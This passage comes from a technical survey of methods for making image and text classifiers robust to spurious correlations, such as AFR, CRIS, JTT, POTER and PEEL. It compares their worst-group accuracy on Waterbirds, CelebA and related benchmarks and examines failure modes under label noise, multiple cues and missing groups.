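The balanced data is essential because, if the data kept the original correlation, using the background would still lower the new layer's training loss. DFR therefore needs group labels for training, though only on the validation set. The paper argues that such labels, when available, should be used to improve the model and not only to tune it, which is consistent with the comparison between SSA and JTT.

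### Retraining on a held-out split

*Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* tested whether a training set with group labels would work as well as held-out data for retraining the final layer. Its method, known as CRIS or CROIS, retrains that layer with group DRO on examples that the network has not seen.

| What the final layer trains on | Waterbirds | CelebA |
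|---|---|---|
| The same images as the rest of the network | 75.2% | 69.2% |
| A separate 30% of the training set | 89.6% | 90.6% |
| A separate 10% of the training set | 83.5% | 90.3% |
| Half of the validation set | 90.9% | 88.5% |

The first row is much worse because the network has memorised its training images, and their representations differ from those of new images in the same group. The drop at 10% on Waterbirds is probably due to the tiny sample, which would contain about six waterbirds on land.

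Restricting group DRO to the final layer also helps. In one comparison on the separate 30%, retraining only the final layer gave 90.2% on Waterbirds and 90.4% on CelebA, while retraining the whole network gave 79.8% and 78.3%, even after a search for suitable regularisation. A full network can memorise the few minority examples much more easily than a single layer can.

CRIS also makes the first stage easier to tune. It keeps the ERM model with the highest *average* validation accuracy, because models with higher average accuracy generally had better features. This selection needs no group labels, whereas selecting JTT's first model does. With 5% of the validation labels, CRIS reached 87.8% on Waterbirds and 87.3% on CelebA, slightly above SSA and well above JTT.

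(The paper's main comparison lists JTT at 88.1% on CelebA, which would put it almost level with CRIS. Liu and colleagues report 81.1%, so this is probably a copying error.)

### AFR: JTT's idea in the last layer

Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, removed the need for group labels when retraining the final layer. Their method, AFR, trains an ERM model to convergence on 80% of the training set. It then runs the model on the other 20% and gives each example a weight

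$$\mu_i \;\propto\; \beta_{y_i}\, e^{-\gamma\, \hat p_i}$$

Apart from $\beta_{y_i}$, which is one divided by the size of the example's class, this is the same weighting as MARLA's, with $\hat p_i$ the probability of the correct label and $\gamma$ the strength. The new final layer $\phi$ minimises

$$\sum_i \mu_i\, \ell_i(\phi) + \lambda\, \lVert \phi - \hat\phi \rVert^2$$

The second term keeps it close to the original layer $\hat\phi$, so that it does not sacrifice the majority groups.

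With $\gamma = 4.4$, an image whose correct label the model assigns a probability of 10% gets about 42 times the weight of an image in the same class whose correct label is assigned 95%. On Waterbirds, each group then has between 15% and 31% of the total weight, compared with between 1% and 73% originally.

AFR doesn't need to stop training its first model early, because it identifies errors on new images, where even a fully trained model does worse on the minority groups.

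AFR reached 90.4% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, 82.0% on CelebA and 68.7% on CivilComments. Compared with JTT's published scores, it is 3.7 points higher on Waterbirds, about 1 point higher on CelebA and slightly lower on CivilComments. These scores still depend on validation group labels for tuning, but $\gamma$ did not need to be chosen precisely. AFR beat ERM on Waterbirds at every value from 0 to 30. Even $\gamma = 0$, where the weights only balance the classes, gave a clear improvement. Tuning with five labelled validation images gave nearly the full gain, whereas DFR, which has to train on those images, did worse than ERM.

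The methods differ far more in training time than in accuracy. Qiu and colleagues measured average training time across their benchmarks and found that AFR added 6% to ERM's, JTT 205% and CnC 550%. JTT takes three times as long as ERM, rather than twice, because strong regularisation slows the first model's training and the extra copies of misclassified examples lengthen each epoch of the second. Tuning widens the gap, since AFR can reuse one ERM model for every setting tried.

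On CelebA, AFR has the same limit as JTT. Blond women also have fairly high losses, and they outnumber blond men by more than 16 to 1, so any weighting that favours high losses mostly favours blond women. Qiu and colleagues trained a neural network to find the weights that best balanced the groups, given only the ERM model's predictions and the class labels, but it could not balance them either. Retraining the final layer with weights based on the true groups reached 86%.

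CnC does considerably better than AFR on CelebA, at 88.8%, but this advantage may come more from a better guess at each person's gender than from retraining the whole network. DFR reached 88.3% with an ordinary ERM network and a new final layer, so the ERM representation was good enough to nearly match CnC.

### Contrastive adapters

A second full training run may not be possible for very large pretrained models. In *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness*, Zhang and Ré (2022) applied CnC's idea to such models. They froze the model and trained only an *adapter*, a two-layer network that transforms the pretrained model's output.

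The pretrained model also replaces CnC's first model. CLIP can classify an image without further training by comparing it with a short text for each class, such as "photo of a waterbird". Images that CLIP misclassifies become anchors, and correctly classified images of the same class become positives. The negatives are the anchors' nearest neighbours from other classes. As in CnC, the adapter trains on a contrastive loss and cross-entropy together. The images CLIP misclassified make up half of each cross-entropy batch.

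The table gives worst-group accuracy for two versions of CLIP, one with a ResNet-50 and one with the larger ViT-L/14. The balanced linear classifier treats CLIP's correct and incorrect predictions as groups, and its row shows the better result from two ways of balancing them.

| Method on frozen CLIP | Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | CelebA, ResNet-50 | Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | CelebA, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
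| No training | 36.6% | 74.0% | 25.7% | 62.1% |
| Linear classifier, ERM | 7.9% | 11.9% | 65.9% | 28.3% |
| Adapter, ERM | 60.8% | 36.1% | 78.4% | 36.7% |
| Linear classifier, balanced | 63.9% | 89.6% | 65.9% | 83.7% |
| Contrastive adapter | 83.7% | 90.0% | 86.9% | 84.6% |

The contrastive adapter adds about 20 points on Waterbirds but less than a point on CelebA, where balancing by CLIP's errors gives almost the whole gain. The ResNet-50 version trains 263,424 parameters, about 1% as many as a full ResNet-50 has, and scores higher than CnC on CelebA. The method uses group labels only for tuning, on the validation set.

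Adapters depend on the frozen model already representing the features the task needs, and Zhang and Ré warn that it may not if the new data is very different from the pretraining data. The contrastive adapter also did worse than an ordinary one on a dataset of animal photographs with balanced groups, scoring 62.0% against 70.7% with the ResNet-50.

### Current standings on Waterbirds and CelebA

The next table organizes published worst-group accuracies by the group labels each method used. The newest results, from December 2025 and 2026, all come from methods that used no group labels.

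| Group labels used | Method | Year | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | NSF | 2025 | 91.1% | 84.3% |
| None | MARLA | 2026 | 90.1% | – |
| None | SAGE | 2026 | 89.5% | 85.7% |
| None | XRM with group DRO | 2023 | 88.1% | 89.1% |
| Validation, for tuning | LaBonte and colleagues' method | 2023 | 93.0% | – |
| Validation, for tuning | AFR | 2023 | 90.4% | 82.0% |
| Validation, for tuning | CnC | 2022 | 88.5% | 88.8% |
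| Validation, for tuning | JTT | 2021 | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| Validation, for tuning | GIC with mixup | 2024 | 86.3% | 89.4% |
| Validation, for tuning | Contrastive adapter, ResNet-50 | 2022 | 83.7% | 90.0% |
| Validation, for training and tuning | DFR | 2022 | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| Validation, for training and tuning | PG-DRO | 2023 | 91.0% | 90.0% |
| Validation, for training and tuning | CRIS | 2022 | 90.9% | 88.5% |
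| Validation, for training and tuning | SSA | 2022 | 89.0% | 89.8% |
| Training and validation | Group DRO | 2019 | 91.4% | 88.9% |
| Training and validation | Group subsampling | 2021 | 89.1% | 85.6% |

The scores come from different papers with different baselines and pretrained networks, so gaps of a point or two mean little. On Waterbirds, the three label-free methods from 2025 and 2026 score within 2 points of group DRO and higher than JTT does with validation labels.

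None of those three methods trains a second full classifier, although SAGE is not cheap, because it has to fine-tune an image generator.

On CelebA, NSF and SAGE are still 3 to 5 points below group DRO. XRM has the best label-free score in the table, 89.1%, but requires training three networks.

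## Conditions under which the methods fail

Most of the scores so far come from datasets with few wrong class labels, one known spurious attribute that is easy to learn, and at least a few dozen minority examples. A new dataset may not have all of these properties.

### Wrong class labels

JTT treats a landbird on land mislabelled "waterbird" the same way as a real waterbird on land, because a first model that relies on the background predicts "landbird" for both.

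If 5% of the Waterbirds training labels are wrong, spread evenly over the images, about 240 images are mislabeled, more than four times the 56 images of waterbirds on land. The next table estimates where these mislabeled images end up. It uses the first model's error rates from the reconstructed Waterbirds error set and assumes that the label noise doesn't change those rates.

| True group | Training images | Mislabelled | Mislabelled, in error set | Correctly labelled, in error set | Copies with wrong label after upweighting by 100 |
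|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 175 | 175 | 4 | 83% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 9 | 6 | 65 | 8% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 3 | 0 | 47 | 1% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 53 | 46 | 129 | 25% |
| Total | 4,795 | 240 | 227 | 245 | |

Almost half of the images in the error set are now mislabelled, and these outnumber the correctly labelled images of waterbirds on land by nearly five to one. After upweighting, most copies of landbird-on-land images have the label "waterbird".

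*Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) tested JTT on Waterbirds with randomly flipped training labels. With 10% of the labels flipped, JTT's worst-group accuracy fell from 84.6% to 56.5%, below ERM's 64.8%. With 20% flipped, it fell to 6.0%, and average accuracy was only 13.5%, far worse than guessing. The estimate above suggests that at 20% noise, wrong labels would make up 96% of the copies of landbirds on land and 61% of the copies of waterbirds on water, so the final model would learn the wrong answer for most images. The estimate is too pessimistic at 10% noise, where average accuracy was still 67.0%, perhaps because the network can memorise a few hundred repeated images without changing how it classifies the rest.

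The next table shows worst-group accuracy as the share of flipped training labels rises. The first five rows come from Oh and colleagues, and the rest from *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, the October 2026 paper that introduced POTER.

| Method | Waterbirds: 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | CelebA: 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
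| ERM | 68.7% | 64.8% | 64.9% | 62.9% | 48.7% | 47.7% | 48.0% | 48.5% |
| Learning from Failure | 71.0% | 71.0% | 72.6% | 66.0% | 78.8% | 8.0% | 2.7% | 5.2% |
| JTT | 84.6% | 56.5% | 6.0% | 2.7% | 82.2% | 74.8% | 24.5% | 15.1% |
| SSA | 88.7% | 87.2% | 80.3% | 74.7% | 89.9% | 73.5% | 67.4% | 63.2% |
| END | 82.8% | 84.2% | 83.2% | 81.8% | 82.6% | 79.7% | 81.1% | 77.8% |
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 72.9% | 54.3% | 52.2% | 89.3% | 66.9% | 59.5% | 54.8% |
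| AFR | 88.3% | 58.7% | 61.2% | 52.9% | 80.9% | 69.4% | 67.7% | 58.8% |
| KNN-RAD | 91.0% | 82.4% | 74.7% | 68.9% | 83.9% | 80.0% | 78.1% | 70.2% |
| POTER | 90.9% | 89.4% | 87.9% | 85.3% | 90.4% | 87.6% | 82.8% | 78.2% |

ERM's score barely changes under label noise because each wrong label counts only once. Group DRO's score drops a lot even though it has group labels, because mislabelled examples keep a group's loss high however well the model classifies the rest of the group. SSA also uses group DRO, but its score holds up much better on Waterbirds. The scores for SSA and group DRO come from different studies, so differences in the studies' settings may explain the gap.

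Neither study tested CnC, but its batches have the same weakness. With 5% label noise, 228 images labeled "waterbird" would have a land background, and 175 of them would be landbirds. If the first model's predictions matched the backgrounds exactly, about 13 of the 17 positives for a waterbird on water would be landbirds.

The easiest way to notice the problem is to look at the error set. In the 5% example, a random sample of 50 images from it would contain about 24 wrong labels, compared with two or three in a sample of 50 from the whole training set. Another warning sign is a sharp drop in accuracy on the majority groups as the upweight factor rises.

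### Choosing examples without relying on loss

END, the remedy that Oh and colleagues propose, selects examples by the first model's uncertainty instead of its errors. It measures uncertainty by the entropy of the predicted probabilities,

$$H = -\sum_{c} p_c \log p_c$$

which does not involve the label. Suppose the model is 97% sure that a mislabelled landbird on land is a landbird, but only 60% sure about a waterbird on land, where the bird and the background conflict. The losses are 3.5 and 0.9, so a method that looks for high losses picks the mislabelled image. The entropies are 0.13 and 0.67, so END picks the waterbird.

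This works only if the first model neither memorises the wrong labels nor becomes overconfident. END therefore trains it with the loss $2 - 2p_y$, which is twice the generalised cross-entropy of Learning from Failure at $q = 1$ and limits the influence of examples the model gets badly wrong. END also penalises overconfident predictions and averages the outputs of several versions of the network saved during training. The second stage trains a new model with the uncertain examples repeated, much like JTT. On clean Waterbirds data END scores slightly below JTT, but at 30% noise its score drops by only 1 point.

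POTER compares each training image with a *reference set* of validation images whose groups are known. In the standard version, the reference set contains only minority images. A pretrained network represents all the images as vectors, and POTER then calculates the cheapest way to move the weight of the training images in each class onto the reference images in that class. Each training image gets a number $f_i$ that shows how much the total cost would rise if that image had more weight. Its weight in training is

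$$w_i \propto e^{-f_i/\tau}$$

where $\tau$ controls how unequal the weights are. A landbird on land labelled "waterbird" has to match reference images of real waterbirds. It looks unlike them, so its $f_i$ is high and its weight is low. (For the tests with random label noise, the reference set had equal numbers of majority and minority images in each class.)

Weighting training images by their distance to the nearest reference images gives 76.7% worst-group accuracy on clean Waterbirds data, compared with 90.9% for POTER. Many training images can be close to the same few reference images, and a distance measure gives them all high weights. In POTER, they have to share the limited weight of those reference images.

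POTER needs few labelled images to build its weights. With about 60 reference images instead of 599, it still reached 89.8% worst-group accuracy, although the full validation set remained available for tuning. It can also tolerate some errors in the reference set. Flipping 30% of the reference class labels lowered worst-group accuracy to 82.5%.

Noise confined to the minority groups is harder for label-correcting methods to handle. KNN-RAD corrects labels using the labels of nearby images in the representation, then retrains the final layer. When 60% of the labels in both Waterbirds minority groups were wrong, its worst-group accuracy was 7.5%, probably because most of the neighbours it used were wrongly labelled too. POTER, which scored 78.3%, is the best of these remedies for noisy class labels if a small set of correctly labelled validation images is available.

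### Wrong group labels

Errors in the spurious-attribute labels affect different methods. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, studied methods that balance groups using these labels. In their model, the two classes are equally common and each has a minority group with a share $\pi$ of the whole dataset. If a fraction $p$ of the attribute labels are wrong, the share of the data that appears to belong to each minority group is

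$$\pi' = (1-p)\,\pi + p\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - \pi\right)$$

If each minority group makes up $\pi = 2.5\%$ of the data and $p = 5\%$ of group labels are wrong, 4.75% of the data is labelled as belonging to each minority group, and half of those examples really belong to the majority. Balancing the labelled groups should raise each minority group to 25% of the data, but its true share would be only 12.6%. Stromberg and colleagues prove that in this model the advantage over ERM shrinks steadily as $p$ rises and disappears at 50%.

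One remedy, RAD, ignores the attribute labels. It trains a strongly penalised linear classifier on a frozen network's representations, treats that classifier's errors as minority examples and upweights them when refitting the final layer. On several datasets, RAD outperformed methods that used attribute labels with 5% noise. Like JTT, it uses errors as a proxy for group membership, so it is a good choice when the class labels are reliable and the attribute labels are not. KNN-RAD adds label correction for when the class labels are noisy too.

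### Several spurious attributes

When two misleading cues are present, a method can reduce reliance on one and increase reliance on the other. Researchers call this the *Whac-A-Mole* effect and often study it with UrbanCars, a set of composite images of urban and country cars. The background and a second object are both spurious attributes, and the two classes and two binary attributes make eight groups. *ExMap* reports 8,000 training images. According to *Inference Dynamics* (2026), the second object matches the car type 95% of the time.

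Suppose the background also matches the car in 95% of images, and JTT's first model uses only the background. The model's errors are then the cars on misleading backgrounds, but the object still matches the car in 95% of those images. With an upweight factor of 100, the background would match the car in only 16% of the upweighted data, while the object would still match in 95%. JTT would therefore do nothing to discourage the final model from using the object, which would remain an excellent cue.

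Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, found that JTT raised worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars from 20.0% to 71.2% and closed the gap caused by the background. But the object gap, the loss of accuracy when only the object is misleading, widened to 16.4 points.

Alavi explains the effect with a simple linear model. Each cue has a strength $s_j = \log\frac{\rho_j}{1-\rho_j}$, where $\rho_j$ is how often it agrees with the label, and the intended feature has a strength $s_c$ defined in the same way. The classifier is right on a group when

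$$s_c + \sum_{\text{helpful}} s_j - \sum_{\text{misleading}} s_j > 0$$

If the intended feature agrees with the label 90% of the time and each cue agrees with it 95% of the time, the intended feature has strength 2.2 and each cue has strength 2.9. For cars with a helpful background and a misleading object, the total is 2.2 and the classifier is right. If training removes the background cue, which had been cancelling out the object, the total falls to −0.7 and the classifier is wrong. For cars on which both cues mislead, the total improves from −3.7 to −0.7. In this model, removing a cue can never lower worst-group accuracy, even when it lowers accuracy for a particular group.

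The same happened on a version of Waterbirds with a watermark as a second cue. Randomising the background in training lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. Randomising both cues raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. JTT, which changes only how often images appear in training, reached 83.1%.

JTT did worse than ERM on Spawrious, a set of computer-generated dog images whose backgrounds are spuriously correlated with breed. When each breed was linked to one background, worst-group accuracy was 53.7% for JTT and 55.1% for ERM. When groups of breeds shared groups of backgrounds, it was 26.6% for JTT and 34.1% for ERM. These figures may underestimate JTT, because Alavi used the same optimizer for every method and always kept the model from the last epoch. In the same tests, JTT reached only 49.8%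 on CelebA, compared with the 81.1% that Liu and colleagues published.

Besides negation, models trained on MultiNLI can use word overlap as a cue, because a second sentence that repeats words from the first is often entailed by it. HANS is a test set in which this cue is wrong for half the pairs. Alavi found that JTT raised accuracy on that half from 20.0% to 33.8% without any information about word overlap. Overall accuracy on HANS was 58.3%, against 59.0% for ERM, so accuracy on the other half must have fallen from about 98% to 83%. Accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI pairs also fell, from 84.6% to 79.7%. A method with a built-in model of the overlap cue reached 58.5% on the half where the cue is wrong and lost only 1.3 points on ordinary pairs.

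Cues of unequal strength may interact less predictably. *MiMu* (2025) suggests that adding a weak cue can make a model rely less on a strong one, but leaves the question for further study.

A survey, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), warns that tests on known cues do not show whether a model has switched to an unknown one. If the attributes are labelled, a practitioner should report accuracy for every combination of them. If they aren't, a practitioner can alter a suspected cue, for example by replacing the background, and measure how much the model's class scores change. Checking only whether the predicted class changes is less reliable. In a test with eight redundant cues, measuring the scores found all eight, but checking the predicted class found none in three of five runs because, when one cue was altered, the other seven kept the prediction the same.

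Alavi's remedy, PEEL, retrains the model on images in which it has altered every cue found this way. It reached 94.1% worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, where exact edits were possible because the images are composites. With edits from an image generator, a version of PEEL reached 72.0%, about the same as JTT. ShortcutProbe, another method in the comparison, reached 88.5% with only class labels on the validation set, so it looks like the better option when exact edits are impossible. Edits can also introduce label noise. When PEEL altered only the background and 5% of the edits also swapped the bird but kept the old label, worst-group accuracy on the watermarked Waterbirds images fell from 93.4% to 63.4%.

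### Missing minority groups

JTT can upweight examples that break the spurious correlation only if the training set contains some. If every waterbird in the training set were on water and every landbird on land, a first model that relied on the background would make no errors, and JTT and CnC would fail as they do when the first model memorises the training set. Any errors it did make would have other causes. Zhang and colleagues assume in their theory that the training set has at least one example from every group.

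The coloured-digit experiments show how the methods perform as the correlation approaches 100%. At 99.5%, 50 of every 10,000 images have a colour that does not match the digit, spread over 20 groups (five classes with four wrong colours each). JTT still reached 74.5% worst-group accuracy and CnC 77.4%, while ERM scored 0.0%. Above 99%, CnC's advantage over JTT grew. At 99.9%, only 10 images in 10,000 break the correlation, one for every two groups. At 100%, no images break it, so neither method has any mismatched examples to use.

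Several spurious attributes together can leave a group with no training images even when each correlation is well below 100%. Alavi added four cues to 8,000 photographs of cats and dogs, and each cue agreed with the label 95% of the time. If the cues are independent, all four disagree with the label in about 0.0006% of images, which gives an expected 0.05 images in the training set. ERM had 99.2% average accuracy but 0.0% worst-group accuracy, and JTT's worst-group accuracy was 0.2%. Using group labels did not solve the problem, since group DRO reached 34.4% and retraining the final layer reached 43.6%. PEEL reached 71.3% because its edits created the missing combinations. This is close to the roughly 73% that Alavi estimates is possible using the animals alone.

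A very high average accuracy and an almost empty error set, even with strong regularisation, are warning signs. Counting minority examples is more reliable if someone knows which attribute to check. But finding none in a sample doesn't rule them out. If 300 randomly chosen waterbirds are all on water, the share on land could still be as high as 1%.

The best remedy is to collect examples of the missing groups. If only a few are available, they may be more useful for retraining the final layer of a pretrained network than for tuning JTT. Even a network trained on Waterbirds images whose backgrounds always matched the birds had learned to recognise the birds. But this depends on pretraining. Retraining only the final layer on edited images gave 19.0% in the cat and dog experiment, where Alavi trained the network from scratch, and 95.7% on the watermarked Waterbirds images, where the network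 was pretrained.

POTER can also work well with only a few minority examples when its reference set covers them. On a two-class version of the coloured digits without label noise, its worst-group accuracy fell only from 98.4% to 95.1% as the share of images that broke the correlation dropped from 20% to 1%. It does not yet handle groups that are also missing from the validation set. Delzer and Bender argue that validation sets with very few minority examples are more realistic in fields such as medicine, and that published evaluations overestimate robustness because their validation sets contain many.

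### Spurious features that are hard to learn

JTT and CnC also fail if the first model learns the intended feature before the spurious one. The coloured digits that Lin and colleagues used to show that the data alone cannot identify the spurious feature provide a worked example. Take the version in which colour is the intended feature and 15% of the labels are wrong. Colour agrees with the label 85% of the time, and shape, the spurious feature, agrees 75% of the time. A first model that has learned colour misclassifies exactly the images with wrong labels. Upweighting them by $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ reduces colour's agreement with the label to

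$$\frac{0.85}{0.85 + 0.15\,\lambda_{\text{up}}}$$

while shape still agrees 75% of the time, because it is equally reliable on both sets of images. Any factor above 1.9 makes shape the better predictor, and a factor of 6 reduces colour's agreement to 49%. JTT would therefore teach the final model to use the spurious feature. EIIL, which would split these images in the same way, did far worse than ERM on this task.

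If the labels are correct, the failure is less harmful. The first model's errors are difficult images, with about the same share of minority examples as the rest of the data, so upweighting them doesn't change the correlation. Ordinary training may also need little correction, as with the networks Nam and colleagues trained to identify the colour of a digit.

A spurious feature that is about as hard to learn as the intended one is probably a greater practical risk, because the final model can rely on it without the first model ever isolating it. The artificial "staircase" data of Qiu, Kuang and Goel are the clearest controlled example of this.

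Early errors are a poor proxy for group membership when the network learns the spurious feature late. A practitioner with validation group labels can detect this by measuring the first model's accuracy on each group after every epoch. On Waterbirds, a large gap between majority and minority groups appears early. A gap that starts small and grows only later in training indicates the problem. CnC uses the same gap to choose its first model, so the problem would also be visible there if no candidate had a large gap.

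The best available remedy is to train an attribute predictor on a small labelled set, as SSA does, because the predictor learns the attribute directly, regardless of which feature the classifier would learn first. But if the attribute is hard for the first model to learn, it may also be hard to learn from a few dozen labels, so this remedy could need far more labels than it did on Waterbirds or CelebA.
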